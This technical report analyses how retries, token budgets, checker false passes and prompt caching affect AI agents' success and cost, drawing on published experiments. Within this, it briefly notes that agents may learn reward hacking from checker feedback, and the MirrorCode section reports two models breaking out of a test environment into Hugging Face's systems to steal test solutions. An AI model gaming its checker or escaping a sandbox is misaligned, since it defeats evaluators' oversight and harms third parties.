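After $k$ attempts, the agent has solved nearly all tasks with $p$ well above $1/k$ and hardly any with $p$ well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with $p$ below $1/k$. If the share of tasks with $p$ below $x$ is $x^{\alpha}$, the unsolved share roughly follows the power law $k^{-\alpha}$.

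With $\alpha=1$, all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 are equally common, and the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is exactly $1/(k+1)$. With $\alpha=1/2$, a tenth of the tasks have a success probability below 1%. In that case, 8.8% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000, so making 100 times as many attempts solves about nine tenths of the remaining tasks.

The exponent depends on the model and the tasks. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues fitted $b=-0.11$ for the same model. Halving $-\log(\text{coverage})$ there takes about 500 times as many attempts, compared with five times on MATH.

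A power law fitted to a few hundred attempts may also stop holding as attempts increase. If every task has at least some minimum chance of success, the failure rate will eventually fall exponentially again. If some tasks are impossible, coverage will level off below 100%. A model that gives every possible text some probability will in principle solve every task eventually, but an older family of models called Pythia solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

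### False passes put a ceiling on accuracy

Now suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. Each attempt has three possible outcomes: the checker accepts a correct result, with probability $p$; it accepts a wrong one, with probability $(1-p)f$; or it rejects a wrong one and the agent tries again. With endless retries, the result that the checker finally accepts is correct with probability

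$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

For a false-pass rate of 5%, this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Accepted results that are correct | Average attempts until the checker accepts something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 69% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 17% | 16.8 |

A checker that is quite reliable on easy tasks is nearly useless on very hard ones, because hard tasks produce many more wrong results for it to accept by mistake. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but for a given task, an accepted result is as likely to be wrong on the fiftieth attempt as on the first.

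False passes also make retrying look more efficient than it is. At $p=0.01$, the agent stops after 17 attempts on average, compared with 100 if the checker were perfect. Over many such tasks, it still uses 100 attempts for every correct result, and each correct result comes with about five wrong ones that also passed the checker.

The calculation is easier in odds. A checker with $f=0.05$ multiplies the odds of a correct result by 20. At $p=0.01$, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. Reaching 95% accuracy on this task would require a false-pass rate of about 1 in 1,900.

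For this reason, Stroebl and colleagues point out that a weak model can't always catch up with a strong one by trying more often. If 69% of the weak model's accepted results are correct, a model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt is more accurate, however many times the weak model tries.

False rejections only add attempts when the checker never passes a wrong result, but here they also lower accuracy. Suppose the checker also rejects half of all correct results. At $p=0.1$ the accuracy then falls from 69% to 53%, because the agent must produce more results for each correct one that passes, and each extra wrong result is another chance of a false pass.

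When tasks differ in difficulty, false passes make up a larger share of accepted solutions with each attempt, because the remaining tasks are harder on average. Stroebl and colleagues modeled this with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the agent solves these 87% of the time on each attempt. It solves the rest 13% of the time, and the checker accepts a quarter of wrong solutions. Of the solutions accepted on the first attempt, 84% are correct. The share falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and eventually approaches 37%.

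If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the best limit in this model is two attempts, even when attempts are free. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one.

### Checkers that give scores

Many checkers, such as a model acting as judge, give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the minimum score for accepting an answer. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more correct ones. A checker's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold.

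Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, accuracy under repeated sampling depends only on this curve and the model's chance of success. Different parts of the curve matter at different budgets. A small budget requires a lenient threshold, so accuracy depends on whether the checker can reject some wrong answers without losing correct ones. The threshold can be extremely strict when the budget is very large, and accuracy then depends on what share of the highest-scoring answers is correct.

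If a correct answer is 20 times as likely as a wrong one to get a top score, accuracy has the same ceiling as it does with a checker that passes 5% of wrong answers. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, accuracy can reach 100%.

As a result, a checker's performance over a few attempts doesn't show how well it will do over many. Dorner and colleagues showed that the same early results are compatible with any final accuracy from zero to perfect. Even if the checker's curve never bends the wrong way, further attempts might bring no improvement or might lead to perfect accuracy.

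The experiments testing the theory used small and medium-sized Qwen and Llama models to answer mathematics questions, with other models as judges. On GSM8K, a small judge and a larger one gave the same accuracy at low budgets, but the larger judge gave noticeably higher accuracy at high budgets.

The theory also compares two ways of using a score. Rejection sampling generates answers one at a time and stops at the first that passes the threshold. Best-of-N always generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With a well-behaved curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of answers. For example, with a perfect checker and $p=0.5$, best-of-two finds a correct answer 75% of the time. Rejection sampling also needs two answers on average but always ends with a correct one, because it stops early if the first answer is correct and keeps going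 if the first two are wrong.

The advantage disappears as the budget grows, and both methods approach the same limit. Best-of-N is also easier to run in parallel and uses a predictable number of tokens.

### One long run or four short ones

An agent with a fixed token budget can use it for one long run or divide it among four short ones. Suppose the long run succeeds 60% of the time and each short run succeeds with probability $q$. Four short runs are better if

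$$1-(1-q)^4>0.6,$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 20%. At $q=0.3$ the four runs together succeed 76% of the time, and at $q=0.1$ only 34%.

These figures assume a perfect checker that picks out a correct result whenever there is one. If somebody chose one of the four results at random, it would be correct with probability $q$, so splitting the budget would lower the chance of success from 60% to roughly 20%. Even a fairly good checker reduces the success rate somewhat. With a false-pass rate of 5% and $q$ just at the threshold, the agent delivers a correct result 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time.

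At the threshold, a long run that succeeds about 60% of the time is equivalent to four quarters in a row, each with a 20% chance of finishing the task. The long run is better if the agent's chances improve as it goes on, perhaps because it has learned how the project works. Short runs are better if its chances get worse, perhaps because it chose a bad plan at the start and keeps following it. If the shortest possible solution needs more than a quarter of the budget, $q$ is zero and no number of short runs will help.

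### Rereading and caching

A quarter of the token budget is enough for more than a quarter of the rounds, which favors short runs. By the formula from the start of the report, an agent reads $ns+a\,n(n-1)/2$ tokens in $n$ rounds, where $s$ is the length of the first prompt and $a$ is the number of tokens each round adds. Once the conversation is much longer than the first prompt, the second term dominates, and doubling the number of rounds nearly quadruples the tokens read.

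With $s=10{,}000$ and $a=2{,}000$, an agent reads 15.5 million tokens in a run of 120 rounds. A quarter of that is enough for 57 rounds, so four short runs give 228 rounds in total on the same token budget.

Caching changes the prices. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most Claude models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. The table applies the Fable 5.2 prices to the example, leaving out output tokens:

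| Rounds | Tokens read | Input cost without caching (dollars) | Input cost with caching (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.17 million | 9.36 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 4.14 million | 33.12 | 2.08 |
| 120 | 15.48 million | 123.84 | 5.53 |

Caching makes the squared term much smaller but doesn't remove it. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) explains in an appendix that caching lowers the coefficient on the square of the number of rounds and raises the coefficient on the number of rounds, because storing text costs extra. Going from 30 rounds to 120 multiplies the cost by about 6 with caching, and by 13 without. The squared term takes longer to matter at today's lowest prices. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, then once the conversation passes 25,000 tokens at a cache price of 0.1, or 100,000 tokens at 0.025, re-reading it costs more than storing the new text.

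Estimates that ignore caching can therefore be far too high. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, simulated the cache on 600 recorded coding runs and found that ignoring it overstated the cost about sevenfold. But even with caching, the cost of a session can grow faster than the number of rounds. Alderson, in *Watch out for cache read costs*, priced a hypothetical session with Claude Opus 5. Going from 20 rounds to 100 raised the bill from 2.32 to 21.34 dollars, and cutting the number of rounds by 10% saved around 16%.

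The number of tokens multiplied by the number of calls drives the cost of re-reading, as exe.dev's *expensively quadratic* observes. An agent that needs a whole file should read it in one call instead of five.

These prices also affect the choice between a feedback retry and a fresh one. In the example, 30 more rounds after the first 90 cost $1.90, enough for a new run of 56 rounds. Continuing is therefore cheaper only if the earlier work saves at least 26 rounds. exe.dev suspects that starting over is very often cheaper, but when it wrote that, cache reads on the model it used cost 0.1 times the input price. Lower cache-read prices weaken the case for starting over.

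A loop like Huntley's gets some of both benefits, because it clears the conversation but keeps the work. An agent can also drop old material to keep its prompt at a fixed size, so that the total number of tokens it reads grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. With the illustrative numbers in *Agentic Context Management* (2026), re-reading everything takes about 6 times as many tokens as a fixed-size prompt at 100 rounds and 13 times as many at 200. But the dropped material may include something the agent needs, and changing the start of the prompt makes the cached text after the change unusable.

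Slow checkers cause a similar problem. If a test suite takes longer than five minutes, the cached conversation may expire while the agent waits. Caching 68,000 tokens again on Fable 5.2 costs 68 cents, while reading them from the cache would have cost between one and two cents.

Kumar shows that switching to a cheaper model partway through can cost more than it saves for the same reason, because the new model has no cached conversation. Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price is a quarter of Fable 5.2's, but reading a conversation afresh with Sonnet 5.5 costs ten times as much as reading it from the cache with Fable 5.2. The switch saves money only if enough rounds remain to recover that cost.

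### Where the assumptions fail

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ assumes that attempts are independent, which may be nearly true of fresh retries on a single task with a known $p$. The usual mistake is to use the average success rate from a whole benchmark as $p$, which always overstates the benefit of retries. With an average of 50%, the formula gives 94% coverage after four attempts, but coverage in the half-easy, half-hard example is only 67%.

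The formula is also too optimistic when attempts at the same task can fail together, for example because a website they all need is down. Varying the instructions or the model between attempts may give better results than the formula predicts, because the attempts are less likely to fail for the same reason.

The success probability can also change over time. A provider may update the model, or a supposedly fresh attempt may start with files left behind by an earlier one. Either can raise or lower the probability.

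The cost $c$ varies too. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one task took between 7 and 18 rounds on the same setup. If hard tasks are also expensive, retries cost more than formulas with a constant $c$ suggest, because the tasks left to retry are mostly the hard ones. Retries cost less if hard tasks fail quickly. $c$ should also include any payment for checking, such as for a reviewer's time.

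The formula also simplifies by using a single false-pass rate. A test suite that doesn't cover registration without an email address will always pass code that wrongly allows it, while another suite may catch every mistake. If false passes are concentrated in some tasks, average accuracy can be higher than the formula gives. At $p=0.1$, if half the tasks have $f=0$ and half have $f=0.1$, unlimited retries end in a correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 69% if every task has $f=0.05$. For the tasks with $f=0.1$, the figure is only 53%. An agent that sees the checker's reports may also get better at reward hacking, which raises the false-pass rate with each attempt and lowers accuracy below the formula's value.

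Feedback is the biggest departure from independent attempts, and it can help or hurt. An error message may lead the agent to the fault, or the agent may keep repairing a design that can't work. When feedback helps, the marginal cost of a completion can fall from one attempt to the next, so stopping at the first attempt that doesn't pay for itself can be a mistake. Suppose the first attempt succeeds 20% of the time, a second attempt with the error report succeeds 50% of the time, and a completion is worth $4c$. The first attempt costs $c$ and returns only $0.8c$ on average, so the one-step rule would reject the task. But the two attempts together complete 60% of tasks at an average cost of $1.8c$, returning $2.4c$. An operator who expects feedback to help therefore has to compare whole plans, such as one attempt against two or five.

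## Experiments that allow more attempts and larger budgets

The formulas in the last section need a success probability for each task, which nobody knows for real agents. Experimenters can instead allow more attempts, or a longer attempt, and record how many tasks the agent has solved at each point.

### Ten thousand attempts at small problems

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested large numbers of fresh retries with models that are now long out of date. Besides GSM8K, MATH and CodeContests, they used MiniF2F-MATH, which contains mathematical statements to prove in Lean, and SWE-bench Lite, which contains real bug reports that a programmer can fix by changing one file. On all but the bug reports, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote 10,000 separate answers to every problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each bug report, and every attempt was a whole agent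 run with tools for searching and editing the code.

Coverage rose with more attempts on all five sets. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the bug reports with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On CodeContests, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

Retrying a cheap model could also cost less than using a better one once. Five attempts at every bug report with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of them. A single attempt at each report cost $39 in total with GPT-4o and solved 24%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. The cost per solved report was about 12 cents for DeepSeek, 54 cents for GPT-4o and 64 cents for Claude.

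These prices assume that something picks out the successful attempt for free. The experiment used the benchmark's own grading tests for this, but a developer with a new bug report has no such tests. For 11.3% of the bug reports, the tests could also give different results on the same code, so an agent with 250 attempts had many chances to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues removed those reports and found similar results. On CodeContests, the tests instead rejected some correct solutions. This happened for 35 of 122 problems that came with Python solutions known to be correct.

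### The same experiment with a proof checker

The 130 MiniF2F problems avoid most of this trouble because Lean checks the proofs. With one attempt each, the 8-billion-parameter Llama proved fewer statements than GPT-4o, but with enough attempts it proved more than GPT-4o had with one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needs about nine times as much computing per token, and the smaller Llama proved more whenever the two had the same amount of computing.

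Every success here is a proof that somebody could use, whereas a program that has passed a few tests may not be usable. But the models never saw Lean's reports of where a proof goes wrong, which are much of what makes Lean useful to an agent. They wrote a complete proof and, if it failed, started again from nothing. The power law for coverage also fitted worst on MiniF2F, so results from a few hundred attempts would have poorly predicted what 10,000 could achieve.

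### Choosing an answer without a checker

Brown and colleagues used the answer keys for GSM8K and MATH to calculate coverage. Someone with a new problem has no key and must choose among the answers some other way. The researchers tried picking the most common answer, the answer that a separate model scored highest, and the winner of a vote weighted by those scores.

None of the three methods improved much beyond about 100 answers. Between 100 and 10,000 answers on MATH, the smaller Llama's coverage, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, rose from 83% to 98%. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Even with 10,000 answers to choose from, the best method selected a wrong answer more than half the time.

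Voting can't find a rare correct answer, because generating more answers only increases the lead of a common wrong one. The 2024 scoring model could in principle have identified the correct answer by its reasoning, but it mostly failed to. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged over 90% of it valid, even on problems that the answering model seldom got right.

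### Millions of tokens for recent models

An agent that starts afresh on each retry gets no feedback from earlier attempts, and modern agents spend most of their tokens within one long attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the token budget. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

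The experiments used three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same simple agent program, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run.

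Each agent ran ten times on each task. In five runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. A separate model ended any run in which the agent had submitted three equivalent answers in a row.

The tasks came from five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-bench Pro of software changes, and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam has short expert questions in many subjects, and HealthBench has medical conversations that a model grades against criteria written by physicians. The agents had tools only for the first three.

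The table gives averages over the six models, in percentage points except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in that benchmark's own points. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third to adjust for the different sizes of the budget increases.

| Benchmark | Usual limit and new limit (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
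|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains can't be added together, because resubmitting is one of the things an agent does with a larger budget.

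McFadyen and colleagues conclude that agents have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual limits. That seems right for SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is small mainly because the new limit is only 37% above the highest usual one, and the gain per tenfold increase in the limit is close to that on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, though, because a gain of 11.7 percentage points amounts to only about one and a half problems out of 12, and the gain varied a great deal between models.

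### Where the curves flatten

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If $y(B)$ is the percentage solved with budget $B$, the rate of growth at the limit is

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase. They called the curve flat if $g$ was below 1. This is a generous definition of growth, since a curve counts as rising if doubling the budget solved another 0.3% of the tasks. Few people would pay twice as much for that.

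By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, but on HealthBench they had all leveled off before 16,000. The other three benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and the original GPT-5, leveled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving.

A curve can be flat even when more computing could help. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of the runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro ended with tokens left over because the agent kept submitting the same answer. It either had no new approach to try or had judged its answer good enough. An agent program that pushed it toward new approaches might have put the remaining tokens to use. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback used up all their tokens.

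The newer models solved more at the largest budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and were more consistent. They used fewer tokens per success on only four of six benchmarks (the sixth was a set of hacking exercises). A low token limit therefore understates what newer models can do more than it understates what older ones can. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks and found that 42 didn't state the limit.

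### What feedback added

The agents gained from submitting again even without feedback on whether their answers were correct. Reaching 90% of that gain took three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench and three or four on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it took five submissions with feedback and 14 without.

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it raised the gain from 9.3 points to 25.2. Some of that increase probably came from elimination, because an agent that knows its first answer is wrong can submit its second choice, then its third. Reaching 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing, but a question with a short answer may also have only a few plausible candidates. Outside an experiment, nobody who needs the answer to such a question has a perfect checker for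 it. Feedback is more realistic on software tasks, because a project often has tests.

The no-feedback figures are also higher than a user would see, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In effect, the experimenters picked out correct submissions with a perfect checker, which the agent did not have. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks when they scored only the first or only the last submission. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where agents often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-bench Pro, agents tended to keep a correct solution once they had it.

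### One deep run or ten shallow ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to calculate the effect of splitting each budget among ten runs. At the full budget, splitting raised coverage by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 28 points on HealthBench, and between 3 and 6 points on the three benchmarks with tools.

At smaller budgets, splitting the tokens across ten runs gave worse results than spending them all on one. Ten runs overtook one at about 219,000 tokens in total on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above 5 million on Terminal-Bench and above 23 million on SWE-bench Pro. An agent has to read the project and set up its tools before it can solve anything, and each of the ten runs has to repeat that work. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even at 10 million tokens.

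The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. The differences between the grading model's scores and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. Coverage counts a task as solved if any one of the ten runs passes, so scores that are too high raise it more than scores that are too low reduce it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors don't matter because scores were too low as often as too high, but such errors cancel only in an average. The exam's grading was much less likely to inflate coverage, because the judge accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, though it rejected 12% of the correct ones.

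### Hacking tasks and the length of the budget

Hacking exercises suit these experiments because it is easy to confirm whether the agent has obtained a secret text hidden in the target system. AISI had already tested ten models on 71 such exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that around 8% of the exercises were solved only by agents with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

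AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each exercise with the time a skilled person would take, and found that tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time, or a little more slowly. A fixed token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

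A time horizon measured with a small token budget partly reflects that budget. For the best models in the study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon on hacking exercises from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, though it did not finish The Last Ones in every run.

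### Rebuilding whole programs: MirrorCode

The tasks described so far take a person hours or days at most. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to find out how agents do on software projects that would take a person weeks or months. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include small Unix tools, compression and cryptography software, and interpreters for programming languages.

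The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also has the documentation, some of the tests, and a tool it can use any number of times to score its work against those tests. It has no internet access. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* explains its large budgets by noting that most software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even on work that would take a person weeks.

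Few real projects have such a good checker, and MirrorCode is firmly in the class of tasks that Greenblatt expects agents to do best.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass, the new version must print exactly the same text as the original on every one, including error messages. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent that only stored the right outputs for the visible ones would fail. Epoch AI also runs the final scoring in a separate environment without the original program, so that an agent can't pass by calling it. The testers told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

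These precautions are worthwhile because a large budget also gives an agent more time to attack its checker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to steal the solutions to the test (Clark 2026, *Import AI 466*). For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

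### MirrorCode's results

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, when the benchmark came out in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

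The best-known result is the rebuild of gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is between 37 cents and $3.14 for each hour of human work replaced. The range is wide because nobody paid an engineer to do the job, so the human time is an estimate.

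Gotree counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for editing dates. The Decoder reports that unsuccessful runs typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run by some model, and another four had a run that scored above 99%. No run scored above 99% on the remaining four, the hardest of which was ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

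Requiring a program to pass all 2,000 tests is very demanding. A program that gave the right output on 99.9% of inputs, with independent errors, would pass them all only about 14% of the time. Whether the last error matters depends on the use. A biologist who never edits dates could already use the new gotree, but a company replacing a payment system might not accept one wrong output in 2,000.

Accounts of the largest programs disagree. The Decoder says that no model solved any task in the benchmark's "large" class. But the paper, as Clark quotes it, says that agents rebuilt large programs such as pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt, so it evidently counts near misses as successes, which may explain the disagreement.

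One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. At that price, six independent attempts at one program, the number METR makes per task for its time horizons, would cost $15,600. Experiments at this scale can't include thousands of attempts, so they show much less than Brown and colleagues' experiments did about how success depends on the number of attempts. They do show how far an agent can get by retrying with feedback within one very long attempt.

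Epoch has since changed the rules for its public leaderboard. The original experiment allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on small and medium programs and had no time limit. The leaderboard drops the small programs and uses the other 15, each in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. An agent gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so the 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit. Because of these changes, leaderboard scores can't be compared with the 56%. An agent could score lower on the leaderboard simply because the easy programs are gone.

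The agents may also have relied on memory, because the 25 programs are open source and the models were probably trained on the original code. Epoch checked the programs for signs that models could recite their code. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped. A model may also have learned a program's general design without being able to recite any of its code, an advantage it wouldn't have with a company's private software.

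### Why ProgramBench gave the opposite result

ProgramBench also asks agents to rebuild programs without their source code. It tested nine models on 200 programs, and no model fully solved any of them. Yet in MirrorCode's preliminary results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt almost every program up to the size of gotree.

The size of the programs explains part of the gap. ProgramBench includes large programs such as the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. But the models also failed on its compact command-line tools.

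MirrorCode and ProgramBench also specify the task differently. MirrorCode's agents get example tests that show which behavior counts, and they can score themselves against these at any time. Some of ProgramBench's tests cover behavior that the agent has no reason to look for. For example, the tests for Seqtk, a small program for handling genetic sequences, use two subcommands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. An agent that rebuilt everything in the documentation would still fail, which is a false rejection if the aim was to build what the documentation describes.

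When a program must pass every test to count as solved, a few unfair tests per program are enough to reduce the solve rate to zero, so the zero doesn't mean that the agents' programs were useless. Nor does the 56% mean that agents can rebuild half of all software. To measure how much the visible tests help, someone would have to give the same agent the same programs with and without those tests.

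### Paying for attempts instead of training

A company that wants better results can train a better model or let its current one use more tokens. The two Llama models that Brown and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of these options. One answer from the larger model uses as much computing as eight or nine from the smaller one. With the same amount of computing, the smaller model always had higher coverage on MiniF2F, GSM8K and MATH, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests. On GSM8K and MATH, the smaller model's advantage is also only theoretical, because nobody could pick out the extra correct answers without an answer key.

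A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, but it pays for tokens on every task. If extra training costs $T$ and saves $s$ on each task, it pays for itself after $T/s$ tasks. Suppose $50 million of training lets a model succeed in one attempt instead of five, at a dollar per attempt. That saves $4 per task, so the training pays for itself after 12.5 million tasks. Extra attempts are therefore the better choice for rare, valuable tasks, and extra training is better for common ones.

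The gain per token shrinks as agents use more tokens. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found this when it plotted benchmark scores against tokens used, and also found that scores level off. Its paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, discusses what this means for laws that regulate a model according to the computing used to train it. Such laws would miss a lot if anyone could make up for less training by using more computing on each answer. MIRI's trend line averages the ten best models at each level of token use, so the models change along the line. McFadyen and colleagues' curves are better evidence because each follows a single model. They also show falling gains, but many of them hadn't leveled off. Even a steady gain of 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens means that the second 9 points take ten times as many tokens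 as the first.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task can grow because agents take on larger tasks, or because they use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second reason brings agents closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper. The gotree run cost at least 25 times the usual benchmark limit, but it was still very cheap compared with weeks of an engineer's salary.

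### Work that nobody can grade

All of these experiments needed a grader, because plotting success against budget requires counting the successes at each budget. The method therefore can't be used on work where nobody can say what a success is.

The nearest substitute is to withhold the checker from the agent and grade its work afterwards, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their no-feedback runs. This imitates tasks that only trainers can check. However, the tasks in those runs still had to have definite right answers or a list of criteria, which may make it easier for the agent to judge its own work. A question such as whether to enter a new market has neither, and an agent working on it may be much worse at noticing that its first answer was poor.

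Comparisons between benchmarks don't settle the matter either. AISI observes that larger budgets appear to help most where agents can check their own work, and HealthBench, where they can't, had the flattest curve. But HealthBench also gave the agents no tools, and its questions may depend more on what a model knows than on how long it works. Any of these could explain the flat curve, as could noisy grading. Only comparing runs with and without feedback on the same tasks isolates the checker's effect, which was statistically clear on just two of the five benchmarks.

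People can grade open-ended work by reading it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability. Repeating such a test at five budgets with ten attempts each would produce 50 pieces of work per task for each model, and somebody would have to read them all.

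## What recorded agent runs show about cost

Researchers have stored many thousands of agent runs, along with their results and costs. Reanalyzing these runs is much cheaper than making new ones, which can cost thousands of dollars each on MirrorCode's largest programs.

### Replaying stored attempts

Huang took tasks that an agent had already attempted several times and calculated what would have happened if the agent had made those attempts one after another and stopped at the first success. Because the attempts were separate, Huang averaged the results over every possible order.

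Suppose an agent made three runs at a task. Run A failed and cost $1, run B succeeded and cost $0.50, and run C failed and cost $2. With a limit of two attempts, there are six possible orders, and four of them include B, so the completion rate is two thirds. The agent stops after spending $0.50 if B comes first, but if B comes second, it has already paid for a failed run. The agent spends $1.83 on average over the six orders.

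The most detailed figures come from OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents. Using GPT-5, it made four runs at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Bai and colleagues had published what each run cost. Huang's replay gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average spending per task | Cost per completion | Cost per added completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
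| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The second attempt succeeded on only about 16% of the tasks that reached it, the third on 7% and the fourth on 5%. If every task had a 59.7% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would have completed 97% of them. The first attempt cost about 42 cents and each later one about 48 cents, so each additional completed task cost more almost entirely because the remaining tasks were harder, as the mathematics of retrying predicts.

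The $10.14 figure depends on few tasks. When the replay uses all four runs, a fourth attempt can add a completion only if the agent succeeded exactly once and that success comes last. The completion rates imply about 30 such tasks, compared with about 150 that the agent never solved.

Ten dollars may still be a good price, since an engineer paid $120 an hour earns that much in five minutes. But this price, like Brown and colleagues' prices, assumes that the agent can use hidden tests for free to decide when to stop.

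### Two other sets of runs

Huang found the same pattern elsewhere, though the size of the increase varied. The largest set of runs covers 12 combinations of agent program, model and sampling setting, each run ten times on the same 500 bug reports. Huang counted every attempt as one unit of cost. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the cost per completion by 77% in the median combination, with a 95% interval of 71% to 85%.

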